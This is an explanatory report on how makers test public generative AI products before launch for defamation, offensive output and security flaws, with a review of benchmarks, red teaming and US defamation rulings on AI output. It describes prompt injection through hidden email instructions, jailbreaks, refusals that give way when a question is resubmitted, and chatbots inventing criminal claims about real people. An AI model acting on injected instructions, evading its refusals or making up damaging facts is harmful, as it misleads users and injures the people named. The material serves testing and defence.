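# Pre-launch testing of public generative AI products for defamation, offensive output and security vulnerabilities

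## What is launched and what is tested

Pre-launch testing of generative AI is the checking that a company or public body does before it opens a chatbot, search summary, image generator or talking toy to the public. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound in answer to a request. Some checks measure speed, cost and usefulness. Others look for sources of harm, which include false and damaging statements about real people, abusive or hateful replies, and weaknesses that let an outsider reach private data or steer the product. Together, these checks are called the launch test, and the exact version the maker intends to release is called the release candidate.

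### The model and the product

Every generative AI product is built around a model, the trained component that turns an input into text, images or sound. Most people use a model only through a product, which adds standing instructions, filters, data sources, tools and a website or app. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

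The same risk takes different forms in a model and in a system built on it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of hallucination, in which a model makes up a false statement and presents it as fact. A general-purpose model may invent a piece of history, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, which a test of historical knowledge would not catch.

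Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety to GPT-5.3 Instant through both the public ChatGPT website and the API, the programming interface developers use to reach a model. With web search off, the website's answers were correct slightly less often, by two to three percentage points. With search on, the website did better than the API on the safety questions, by 84.4 per cent to 80.6. The two routes also cited almost entirely different web pages. The accuracy gaps are small, and multiple-choice accuracy is weak evidence about defamation or abuse. But turning on search reversed the gap on the safety questions, and a tester who had used only the API could not have known this. The Singapore AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to reach a system the way its users will, with the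 same tools and filters in place.

### Three kinds of failure

Suppose a user searches for a local builder who has never been charged with a crime, and the AI-generated summary includes a false claim that the builder went to prison for fraud. This output could be defamatory. Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to someone else, that harms a person's or company's reputation (the exact elements vary by country). The person harmed may not use the product and may not learn of the summary for months.

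An example of offensive output is a shop's chatbot responding to a customer's message about a late parcel with a slur about her religion. Users sometimes provoke such replies deliberately, as they did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. An input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules is called a jailbreak. Offensive replies can also occur when nobody is trying to provoke them. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an account of Microsoft's own testing, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) judge the accidental case to be probably worse, even when the words are identical, and complain that most research assumes a hostile user.

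A security flaw may expose data, as when a reply to one customer contains another's address, or it may give an outsider some control over the product. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft describe an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends the user a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and shows the user a malicious link. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats instructions in the material it reads as if they came from its user or maker. It works because models do not reliably separate instructions from the text they are supposed to summarise. Many other flaws have nothing to do with the model. In one video-processing product, the Microsoft team found an outdated component through which an attacker could have reached internal systems.

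### One question, from the app to the answer

GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that uses British government guidance to answer questions, is a good case for showing where these failures can arise because its makers have published an unusually full account of it. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) issued a technical record in October 2025. The record's example is the question "How do I apply for a UTR?", which is about a tax reference number.

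When a user types a question into the GOV.UK app, a simple program scans it for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers before any model receives it. If the program finds one, it rejects the question. The scan works by matching patterns, so it catches only the formats its developers anticipated. DSIT accepts that some personal data may get past the scan and relies on later checks to stop it.

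A language model then sorts the question by type, since a greeting, a request for advice and a question about published guidance need different handling. If the model mislabels a harmless question, the product may refuse to answer it. Testers call this over-refusal, which is also a failure, though a less alarming one.

Next, GOV.UK Chat searches its store of about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, filtered from more than 700,000 and cut into short passages, and retrieves the passages closest in meaning to the question. If it retrieves a passage from an out-of-date page, or from a page about a different tax, the answer can be wrong even when the model is working correctly. The government publishes the pages GOV.UK Chat draws on, but a product that searches the open web or a user's inbox takes in text that anyone may have written, and prompt injections usually arrive in such text.

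The model, which in the 2025 version was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, receives the passages and the question. It also receives the system prompt, the maker's standing instructions, which come before the user's message. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the team instructs the model to base its answers only on GOV.UK guidance and to cite the pages it uses. The model can still make up a deadline or a fee despite these instructions. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of system prompts, warns that a maker can also use the prompt to make a well-behaved model put engagement ahead of accuracy, and that users rarely get to see the prompt.

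The app uses a language model again to check the draft answer for unsuitable advice, language, tone and quality, and shows only what passes. This kind of filter can let through a politely worded accusation or block a correct answer. The app shows each answer with links to its sources, and the official guidance page, *About GOV.UK Chat*, includes a warning that AI tools can hallucinate and a request to double-check answers. These measures help users who follow the links, but do much less for a third person about whom an answer is false.

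When a bad answer gets through, it is hard to find the stage that caused it. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who mostly build products on other companies' models. Some teams had plenty of test results but could not act on them because they could not tell whether the prompt, the retrieval or the model was at fault. The obvious remedy, though laborious, is to test the parts separately as well as the whole, as the Government Digital Service does.

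### Why ordinary software testing is not enough

With a conventional program, somebody usually knows the right output. If a tester enters 2 and 3 to be added and gets 6 instead of 5, they look for the faulty line of code. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains why products built on language models often lack a "test oracle", the standard term for whatever decides between pass and fail. A question may have many acceptable answers, and human judges may disagree about which they are. The fault behind a failure may also lie in billions of trained parameters rather than in a line of code.

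Then there is chance. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the mechanism: the model gives every candidate token a probability, and the software picks one by a weighted random draw. If z(i) is the model's score for candidate i, and T is a setting called temperature, the probability of that candidate is

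p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all candidates j. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest score and a high one spreads it out. So if, at some point in a sentence about the builder, the draw gives the word "convicted" a probability of 2 per cent, about one reply in fifty that reaches that point will take the damaging turn. A tester who asks once will probably see nothing wrong.

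A model's answer to the same prompt can change even at a temperature of zero, where the model should always choose the most likely token. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when prompts were repeated exactly at this setting, about 24 per cent of runs with gpt-4o-mini and 9 per cent with llama3.1-8b, both small models, produced distinct outputs. Many of the differences were slight, and the wording still overlapped heavily. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

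The ChatGPT audit is more telling evidence here because it compared the options the system chose, not its wording, which can change without changing the answer. Encarnación and colleagues asked each question three times under each condition. Depending on the condition, the choice changed between runs for 6 to 21 per cent of questions. Refusals were also inconsistent. Four questions drew a refusal, three of them in only one of the three runs. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by resubmitting the question. Six refusals are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion, but they are a good reason not to record a single refusal as a pass.

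No one can list all the possible inputs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 strings of ten words, and although nearly all of them are nonsense, the rest are still far too many for any team to test. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) adds that a reply depends on the dialogue so far and on outside data, so the same question can be a different test a week later. Small changes in wording matter too. Terragni and two co-workers ran about 560,000 automated tests on three models, altering an input and checking whether the output stayed the same or changed as it should. On average, 18 per cent of the tests failed. When they examined 937 of the failures by hand, only about 62 per cent were genuine, which suggests that marking the results is also hard to automate.

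Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that testers can usually reproduce a conventional security flaw, explain it and rate its severity. But when a product gives a harmful reply, testers may not know how often it will recur, what caused it, or whether everyone would agree that it was harmful.

### Four kinds of check

Makers have four main ways of looking for trouble before a full release, and they are poor substitutes for one another.

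A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule. A person, a simple program or an evaluator model (an AI model that judges another system's responses) applies the rule, and the result is often a violation rate, the share of responses that break the rule. Because the prompts stay the same, a maker can compare this month's version with last month's, or one supplier's model with another's. But a model's score is inflated if it has already trained on the prompts, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many models may have trained on the questions later used to evaluate them.

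Red teaming means that people or programs deliberately try to make the product fail. Microsoft assigns red teaming and benchmarking to different teams. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a benchmark can measure only harms that somebody has already defined, whereas a red team can find new ones and tailor its attacks to the setting where the product will be used. A model used for creative writing, for example, calls for different attacks from the same model used to summarise patients' records. Red teaming takes far more human effort than benchmarking and doesn't allow easy comparison between products, but what a red team finds can later become a benchmark item.

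Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers, recommends that an ordinary test set resemble the traffic the product will get and that an adversarial one consist of inputs likely to bring out bad output. A count of red-team successes is therefore not an estimate of how often the public will meet a failure. *Reality Check* (2025) describes red-teaming exercises that include members of the public, because they may stumble on failures, for instance across languages or cultures, that experts would not think to test for.

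A spot test is a small set of hand-made checks for known problems. If an earlier version invented a criminal record for a certain mayor, someone asks the new version about that mayor. The test is quick and shows whether a particular repair has held, but it reveals little about whether the product will invent claims about other people. A "vibe check" is less structured. A developer tries a few inputs and judges the results by feel. Van der Maden and colleagues defend the practice as a sensible adaptation to unpredictable software and want teams to build on it. They also cite an earlier study in which Microsoft teams put 76.6 per cent of their testing effort into manual work, which shows that well-funded companies check by hand too.

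A limited pilot gives a small number of real users access to the product for a short time. DSIT capped one GOV.UK Chat pilot at 2,000 users and four weeks. A pilot reveals questions the team would not have written themselves, but it may miss rare failures and can harm real people.

An exercise by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) suggests that results can differ widely by test method. NIST tested applications with fixed prompts, with red teamers, and with people using them in realistic settings, and scored each for risk from 0 to 10. A meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts, 3.39 under red teaming and 2.80 in realistic use. A travel planner scored higher under red teaming (2.88) than on the fixed prompts (0.72). The figures deserve little weight because there were only eight fixed prompts for meals and five for travel, but in both cases the fixed prompts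 alone would have given a misleading picture of the risks.

### Who takes part

Engineers build the release candidate and run most of the routine checks. They worry about failures they cannot reproduce and late fixes that break something else. Security staff worry about what the product can reach, since an assistant with access to an inbox can do damage that a chatbot without that access cannot. Lawyers worry most about a legal claim from someone named in an output. Communications staff worry most about a screenshot of a bad output reaching the front page, which can happen even if the violation rate is only one in ten thousand.

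The Government Digital Service lists "reputational safety" among its six criteria for GOV.UK Chat, along with factual accuracy. It developed the chatbot's filters with legal advisers, content designers and red teams, including one from the government's AI Security Institute. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them.

Outside testers worry that their findings will come too late or be ignored. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it, including company staff, contractors, university researchers and product managers. Red teaming often began only once the product was finished and about to be released, when there was little room to change the design. One contractor recalled that managers had angrily ordered the attacks to stop because they wanted the defending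 team to win. More than half of those interviewed had under a year's experience, and 17 interviews are too few to show how common such episodes are. Ren and colleagues also point out that an organisation that publishes its red-team results risks its reputation, a pressure hardly limited to China.

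## Choosing which harms to test for

Testing takes time, so a launch test can cover only some potential harms. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British regulator for online safety, gives the hypothetical example of a social media company, used mostly by children, that tests whether its new chatbot will produce eating-disorder content. Testing for this one harm takes 143 working days of staff time if the company has never done red teaming. Ofcom expects that time to fall with practice, but a team facing a dozen harms still has to decide which to test this thoroughly, which to check quickly and which to skip.

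### Working backwards from the impact

Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, breaks every case into five parts, as Bullwinkel and colleagues describe. The *system* is the model or product under test, and the *actor* is the person whose behaviour the testers imitate. The *techniques* are what that person does, recorded in enough detail for someone else to repeat. The *weakness* is the flaw that lets the techniques work, and the *impact* is the resulting harm.

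In the example of the assistant that summarises email, the actor is the scammer, the technique is the hidden instruction, and the weakness is the model's failure to separate instructions from the text it summarises. The impact depends on what the malicious link does. It might install malware on the user's computer or send the user's data to the scammer. Real cases are often more complicated, because one attack may use several techniques and exploit several weaknesses, and a single weakness may need more than one fix.

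Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with impact, although it comes last in the scheme. A team that starts from an outcome, such as a stranger reading a customer's messages, can look for all the routes that lead to it, while a team that starts from a favourite attack learns whether that attack works. Some routes go through the model, and others go through ordinary faults such as an outdated component. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this order makes the findings more likely to matter outside the laboratory.

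The testing team works out which impacts are plausible by looking at what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that cannot read text in a particular encoding cannot follow harmful instructions written in it, so testing for that attack is probably a waste of money. Greater ability can also make new attacks possible. In the team's tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak.

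The same scheme can describe the false claim that a builder went to prison. The impact is a damaged name and lost work. The weakness might be that the search summary merges two people with the same name. The actor is a neighbour who wants a new kitchen, and the technique is to type in the builder's name. The neighbour is not attacking anything, and none of the five parts is specifically for the victim, so a team that starts by listing users and attackers may never think of the builder. Bullwinkel and colleagues give hate speech, violence, self-harm and child abuse content as examples of safety impacts. They do not list defamation, though nothing in the scheme excludes it.

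### Users who mean no harm

Two of the Microsoft team's published cases involve a user who means no harm. In one, testers played people in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative or talked about self-harm, in long conversations with a chatbot. The replies were hard to judge, so the team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable replies from risky ones.

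In the other case, testers asked an image generator for everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. One picture of a male boss with a female secretary is no evidence of bias, but if most of the 50 look like that, the testers have found a stereotype that wasn't in the prompt.

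Ofcom treats ordinary use as one of three common scenarios, alongside deliberate misuse and attempts to get past filters. Its example of ordinary use is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, which told users that eating rocks could be healthy. A tester who thought only about attackers would have had little reason to test for that kind of answer.

### Two published lists

Few teams write their list of harms from scratch. The generative AI volume of NIST's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists twelve risks for organisations to consider, ranging from help with making weapons to the environmental impact of computing.

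Defamation is not one of NIST's twelve risk headings. The nearest is confabulation, NIST's term for hallucination, which it defines as confidently stated false content that may mislead users. That definition fits a customer who relies on an invented refund policy better than it fits the defamed builder, who may never have used the product. The information security heading covers both AI that makes hacking easier and attacks on AI systems themselves, so a maker could test only whether its model helps hackers and still claim to have dealt with information security.

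NIST also warns that current methods of testing before release may be inadequate, unsystematic or badly matched to the setting in which people will use the product. Passing a professional licensing exam written for humans does not show that a model is reliable in that profession, and a jailbreak test may reveal little about reliability either. NIST suggests adding focus groups, red teams that include members of the public, and field tests, which can give some idea of how likely a harm is if enough people take part. In NIST's later exercise with meal and travel planners, the risk scores changed greatly with the method, which suggests that the warning was justified.

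The other list comes from MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops benchmarks for AI. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that covers twelve hazards, with 1,000 prompts for each in the official set. Five of the hazards are physical, such as violent crime and self-harm, and five are non-physical, including defamation, hate and privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on context, and a maker may leave them out where they do not apply. For example, a talking toy needs the test for sexual content, but a writing tool for adults may not.

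NIST describes its risks in general terms, whereas MLCommons states which replies count as violations. It defines a defamatory reply as one that is "both verifiably false and likely to injure the reputation of a living person". This is much easier to apply, but it omits companies, which can sue for defamation in many countries. MLCommons also expressly permits falsehoods about people who have been dead for at least 25 years, but does not say how to treat those who died more recently. The word "verifiably" is a harder problem, because a tester can check a claim that a famous politician went to prison but may have no means of proving that an unknown builder did not.

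The definition of hate is narrow too. A reply breaks the rule if it demeans people for their sensitive personal characteristics, but insults about someone's job, political affiliation or criminal history are acceptable. The rule therefore covers the slur about a customer's religion but not a reply calling her an idiot for choosing the cheapest delivery, which the shop is also unlikely to want on its website.

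The choice of actors is a more serious limitation for defamation. The prompts represent two types of user, both "malicious or vulnerable" people seeking a hazardous reply. One asks directly, and the other knows a little about AI safety and offers a misleading excuse. Neither type includes the neighbour looking for a builder. A product could do well on the defamation prompts by refusing requests to smear people, and still invent a conviction when someone asks an innocent question. The first version also used only English prompts. It judged one reply at a time, so it could not detect harm that builds up over a conversation.

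None of the twelve hazards covers an outsider taking control of a product, though the privacy hazard would apply to some of the consequences, such as a reply containing someone's log-in details. Neither list has a heading for over-refusal, so a chatbot that refused every request would break none of the MLCommons rules.

Ghosh and colleagues call their categories hazards, meaning possible sources of harm, and not risks, which also depend on how likely and severe the harm is. A maker therefore cannot tell from the list which hazard matters most for its product.

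### From a harm to a set of prompts

After choosing a harm, a team has to write prompts that test a chatbot for it. Ofcom's paper, which is not formal guidance, divides a red-team exercise into four stages: assembling the team and setting objectives, writing and entering prompts, analysing the replies, and acting on the findings.

Teams mostly choose which harms to test for in the first stage. An exercise may be open-ended, with testers looking for anything unexpected, or it may target particular harms, which the team can take from its own risk assessment, complaints about earlier versions or the law. The product's features and audience further limit which harms are relevant. In the eating-disorder example, the company agrees on a definition, collects cases that do and do not meet it, and asks the model's original developer about known faults. It then creates two child personas, one who comes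 across the content by accident while asking about exercise or celebrities, and one who has an eating disorder and seeks the content out. The company spends 43 of the 143 days on this preparation before anyone enters a prompt.

The company then writes prompts by hand and uses a language model to vary them until it has 10,000. In Ofcom's story, the chatbot is more likely to produce distressing images than distressing text, especially when a prompt asks it to play a role. The company adds filters and delays the launch until they work. Experts told Ofcom that some real companies skip the fourth stage because they are eager to launch.

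Several of the limits that Ofcom names affect which harms a team can test. In the UK it is a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse material, so testers cannot test for it by trying to produce it. Thorn, a child-safety technology organisation, suggests that if a model can produce both pornography and pictures of children, testers should assume that it can combine them. Sound and video take longer to review than text, which makes harmful content easier to miss. Reviewers also get tired, and one interviewee put the saturation point at about 20 hours of reviewing. Automated classifiers do not tire, but they can make mistakes, such as when one developer's classifier labelled belly buttons as sexual content.

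The same paper concedes that no exercise can fully reproduce what the public will do with a product, and that results from different exercises are hard to compare.

### What one project tested and left out

Apertus is a family of language models from Switzerland. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL lead the project with the national supercomputing centre, and they publish the models, training data and code for anyone to download. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents version 1.5, which comes in two sizes and accepts images and sound as well as text.

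Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. For harms that involve a malicious user, the project team therefore also tested copies from which it had removed the refusals. It ran its manual tests in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, with Serbian standing in for languages with less training text.

At the end of their report, Xu and colleagues set these tests against the NIST and MLCommons lists. In condensed form, their table looks like this:

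| NIST risk | MLCommons hazard | Status | Test or measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons information | Indiscriminate weapons | Evaluated | Manual tests; access for a federal laboratory |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Hate | Evaluated | Three toxicity benchmarks |
| Harmful bias | – | Evaluated | Two benchmarks |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child sexual exploitation | Evaluated | Cases drawn from Swiss court rulings |
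| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sex-related crimes | Partly evaluated | Same source, fewer cases |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Violent crimes | Evaluated | Same source, with some overlap from other tests |
| Confabulation | Defamation | Evaluated | Hallucination benchmark; manual tests with private people |
| Information integrity | Specialised advice | Partly evaluated | Mainly health advice |
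| Information integrity | – | Evaluated | Manual tests for disinformation |
| Information security | Non-violent crimes; specialised advice | Evaluated | Outside tests of usefulness to hackers |
| Human-AI configuration | – | Not completed | Benchmark not ready in time |
| Value chain and components | – | Evaluated | Use of openly available components only |
| – | Suicide and self-harm | Partly evaluated | General benchmark; manual tests not reported |
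| – | Non-violent crimes | Partly evaluated | General benchmark, indirectly |
| Data privacy | Privacy | Mitigated by design | Filtered training data; training method that limits memorising |
| Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Mitigated by design | Filtered training data; same training method |
| Environmental impacts | – | Addressed elsewhere | Estimate of energy use |

The gaps have different causes. The team ran out of time to test "human-AI configuration", NIST's term for problems such as over-reliance on a chatbot or emotional attachment to it. It ran manual tests for suicide and self-harm but did not report them because it could not guarantee that they measured what they were meant to measure. It did little on non-violent crime because laws differ between the many countries where people will use Apertus. Xu and colleagues also state, without giving a reason, that they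 did not specifically test financial, legal or electoral advice. MLCommons's sexual-content hazard has no row.

"Mitigated by design" is the status most likely to mislead. The Apertus team filtered personal information out of the training data and used a training method that makes the model less likely to memorise text word for word. These precautions are sensible, but the table lists no test of whether a user can still extract someone's details. They also wouldn't protect customer records that a company connected to Apertus, because those records were never in the training data.

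A status of "evaluated" also does not mean that the model passed. The defamation row has that status, although the larger model gave false answers to about 60 per cent of the short factual questions in the hallucination benchmark. The information-security row covers only whether the model would be useful to hackers, which is half of NIST's definition. The team also tested whether instructions hidden in images could steer the model, but the table does not mention this. The table also has no row for over-refusal, which the team measured and saw rise steeply during training.

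Readers can find these faults only because the project published the table. Ofcom observes that developers often choose not to disclose what their red teams found.

### The model and its setting

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most AI red teaming focuses too narrowly on models. They trace red teaming back to the war games of the Prussian army and, later, to American military exercises meant to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. They argue that AI companies have kept the attacks but lost much of the critical thinking, and that the companies test systems that are already built and pay too little attention to the people, organisations and other software around them.

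Their alternative keeps the testing of models but adds a wider review in seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the first stage, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, whom the system might harm, and what it must never be allowed to do. A search company's red team, for example, might ask whether its summaries should discuss the criminal records of private individuals. If the answer is no, and the company can enforce it, that decision may protect the company better than using thousands of prompts to test whether the system invents convictions.

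The objection applies more to some testers than to others. Microsoft's red team does attack whole systems, and in one operation it extracted private user data by combining weaknesses in a model with the ability to run code. A test of the model alone would not have found that route. The Apertus project has little choice but to concentrate on the model, because it cannot know what others will build with it. A company that adopts Apertus for its customer-service chatbot would be wrong to treat the project's table as its own launch test.

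A launch test can only partly provide what Majumdar and colleagues ask for, because by the time a release candidate exists, the company has already decided to build the product and has chosen most of its parts. The Chinese testers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed complained about this. A wider review has to start earlier and include people with the authority to question the plan, which a team hired to find faults in a chatbot may not have.

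Singapore has tried testing whole applications rather than the models underneath them. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that also helped develop the MLCommons benchmark, and its parent, a government agency, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot paired organisations that had already deployed generative AI with specialist testing firms. More than 33 companies from ten industries took part, according to the foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* (2025) lists an airport assistant, a bank's internal chatbot and a tool for summarising medical reports among the applications tested.

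The AI Verify Foundation began its pilot with the view that tolerance for error depends on the use, with less tolerance in a clinic than in customer service, and that connecting a model to existing data and systems creates more places for it to fail. Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) reports that the organisers concluded human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. The foundation presents all this as practitioners' experience, not academic research, and one of its aims is to build a market for AI testing. The pilot is useful evidence that outside firms can test whole applications in very different industries, but much weaker evidence of how many failures they catch that a test of the model would miss.

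Alongside the pilot, Singapore drew up a voluntary Starter Kit for companies testing their own applications. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the kit's first four risks as hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. A small company could manage this short list, and it covers adversarial attacks more directly than MLCommons does. As in the NIST list, though, defamation has no heading of its own, and a company that tested for hallucination only with questions about its opening hours and refund policy would never come across defamation.

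## What courts have said about false statements by AI products

MLCommons looks only at a reply's content to judge whether it is defamatory. An American court would also consider who read the reply, whether a reasonable reader would have taken it as fact, how careful the company was and what harm followed. The rulings so far are few and mostly preliminary. None of the American courts discussed below has held an AI company liable for defamation, but a German court has ordered Google to stop showing false claims about a publisher in its AI Overviews.

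### What a plaintiff has to prove

The rules differ between US states, but a plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at fault in doing so, and caused harm. The claim that the builder went to prison is a statement of fact because it can be checked against court records, whereas "the worst builder in town" would be an opinion.

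AI companies have argued that their products do not state facts. *Walters v. OpenAI*, a summary of the best-known American case by the research project Knowing Machines, recounts OpenAI's suggestion that ChatGPT's outputs can never really be factual assertions because they are "probabilistic". A model does select its words by a weighted random draw, but the neighbour who looks up the builder sees only a plain sentence about a prison term.

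The statement must also be about the plaintiff, which gets complicated when a product mixes people up. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's guide *Defamation in the AI Era* covers *Battle v. Microsoft*, a suit over AI output that merged two men with similar names. Each detail in such output may be true of one person or the other. The guide also mentions a class action that treats sexualised images from the chatbot Grok as defamatory, so the statement at issue may not be text.

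Publication means communicating the statement to at least one person other than the plaintiff. If a chatbot makes a false statement about a builder and only he sees it, he has not been defamed, but showing it to one neighbour is enough to count as publication. OpenAI also disputed this element, pointing to terms of use that give users the rights to their outputs and make users "responsible" for them. Publication can also be hard to prove because the victim rarely knows who else has asked, or what answer they got.

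The level of fault a plaintiff has to prove depends on whether they are a public figure. A private person such as the builder usually has to prove only negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", a legal term meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The US Supreme Court set this rule in 1964, and a plaintiff has to meet it with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

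A model has no state of mind in the legal sense, so courts have to consider the state of mind of the people behind it. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, explains in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that the relevant knowledge is the company's, not the AI's. The Delaware Superior Court's opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) is narrower, requiring the plaintiff eventually to prove that the particular people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may ask whether a company was reckless in designing, training or deploying a model likely to produce falsehoods, or in failing to correct them after being notified of them.

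The requirement to prove harm varies most between states. Delaware presumes harm for certain kinds of accusation. Tennessee requires evidence of actual injury, but humiliation or emotional distress is enough, even without financial loss.

### Whether Section 230 applies

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, is the main reason that the victim of a false online comment usually cannot sue the website. It prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. It does not protect anyone even partly responsible for creating the information, so the dispute over AI-generated text is about who provided the words.

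If a neighbour asks a chatbot about a builder and it falsely accuses the builder of fraud, Volokh argues that the AI company made the accusation. The neighbour supplied only the builder's name, and the accusation came from the company's own product. *Large Libel Models?*, his 2023 article, makes this argument, and the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded discussion with him, takes the same position.

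In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley think liability depends on the technical details of each system. A product that quotes a web page word for word resembles a search engine, which Section 230 generally protects, while one that composes a new accusation does not. They oppose blanket immunity for AI but expect plaintiffs to face many other obstacles.

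Search summaries fall somewhere in between. If a local newspaper wrongly reported that the builder was convicted and the summary paraphrases the article, the search company can argue that the falsehood came from the newspaper. That argument is much weaker if the model merged information about two builders with the same name. A test record that keeps only the question and the answer will not show which happened, because the evidence is in the pages the product retrieved.

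The American rulings have not settled whether Section 230 applies to false statements by AI products. The judge in the Walters case decided it on other grounds, and the Delaware opinion does not discuss the statute.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT's summary said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. As Lambert explains in *Defamation in the AI Age*, Walters was not a party to the lawsuit and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found the claim suspicious and knew within about 90 minutes that it was false.

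Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and on 19 May 2025 the judge granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the order at length. The judge gave three reasons, each enough to defeat the claim.

First, the output did not communicate a defamatory meaning. *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains that Georgia law requires a statement that readers could reasonably understand as describing actual facts. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data. He had also seen repeated warnings. OpenAI's terms, as quoted by the Washington think tank AEI, told users not to treat its output "as a sole source of truth". The American Bar Association's *ABA Journal* reports that OpenAI's expert testified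 that the output itself contained warnings and contradictions.

Second, Walters had not proved fault. His lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that "makes up random false statements about others". The judge answered that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise OpenAI would be strictly liable for every false output, however much care it took. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. The judge also found that Walters was a public figure and that he had not shown actual malice. OpenAI's expert had described the company's efforts to reduce errors as "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut the testimony.

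Third, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. He had not asked for a retraction either, which ruled out punitive damages.

The facts were unusually favorable to OpenAI because the only known reader was an expert on the subject who did not believe what he read. Goldman, a law professor, draws only limited lessons from the lawsuit because he has a low opinion of it. One is that if warnings like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a claim, few claims against chatbots will succeed. He also sees a problem with judging a company by industry practice, since OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the standard, and a smaller company without its resources could fall short.

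Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing for the media-law blog Inforrm, doubts that warnings will remain effective, because the more people trust AI in their daily work, the harder it becomes to argue that a reasonable user would not believe it. She thinks a similar claim might also be hard to win in England, where the plaintiff has to show serious harm to reputation, and a single reader who disbelieves the statement is poor evidence of such harm.

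The ruling makes user warnings and evidence of the company's efforts to reduce false output relevant to a launch test. The judge considered the warnings Riehl saw during the conversation along with what Riehl already knew. In the passages that Goldman quotes, the judge credits OpenAI with general work on hallucination and does not rely on any test of what ChatGPT would write about Walters. A better-prepared plaintiff would challenge testimony about that work, and the company would then need records of what it tested, found and changed.

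### Starbuck v. Meta and Wolf River v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in Delaware. His complaint in *Starbuck v. Meta* (2025) alleged that Meta's AI was telling people he had taken part in the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. He and Meta settled in August 2025, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes him as having "dropped" the case. He went on to advise Meta on AI bias. The settlement created no precedent and did not establish that Meta was at fault.

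The only ruling so far in the other case is on which court should hear it. Late in 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel installer in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the company says former customers had read in Google search results that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There had never been such a lawsuit. According to the complaint, Google's AI Overview cited many sources, none of which contained the claim.

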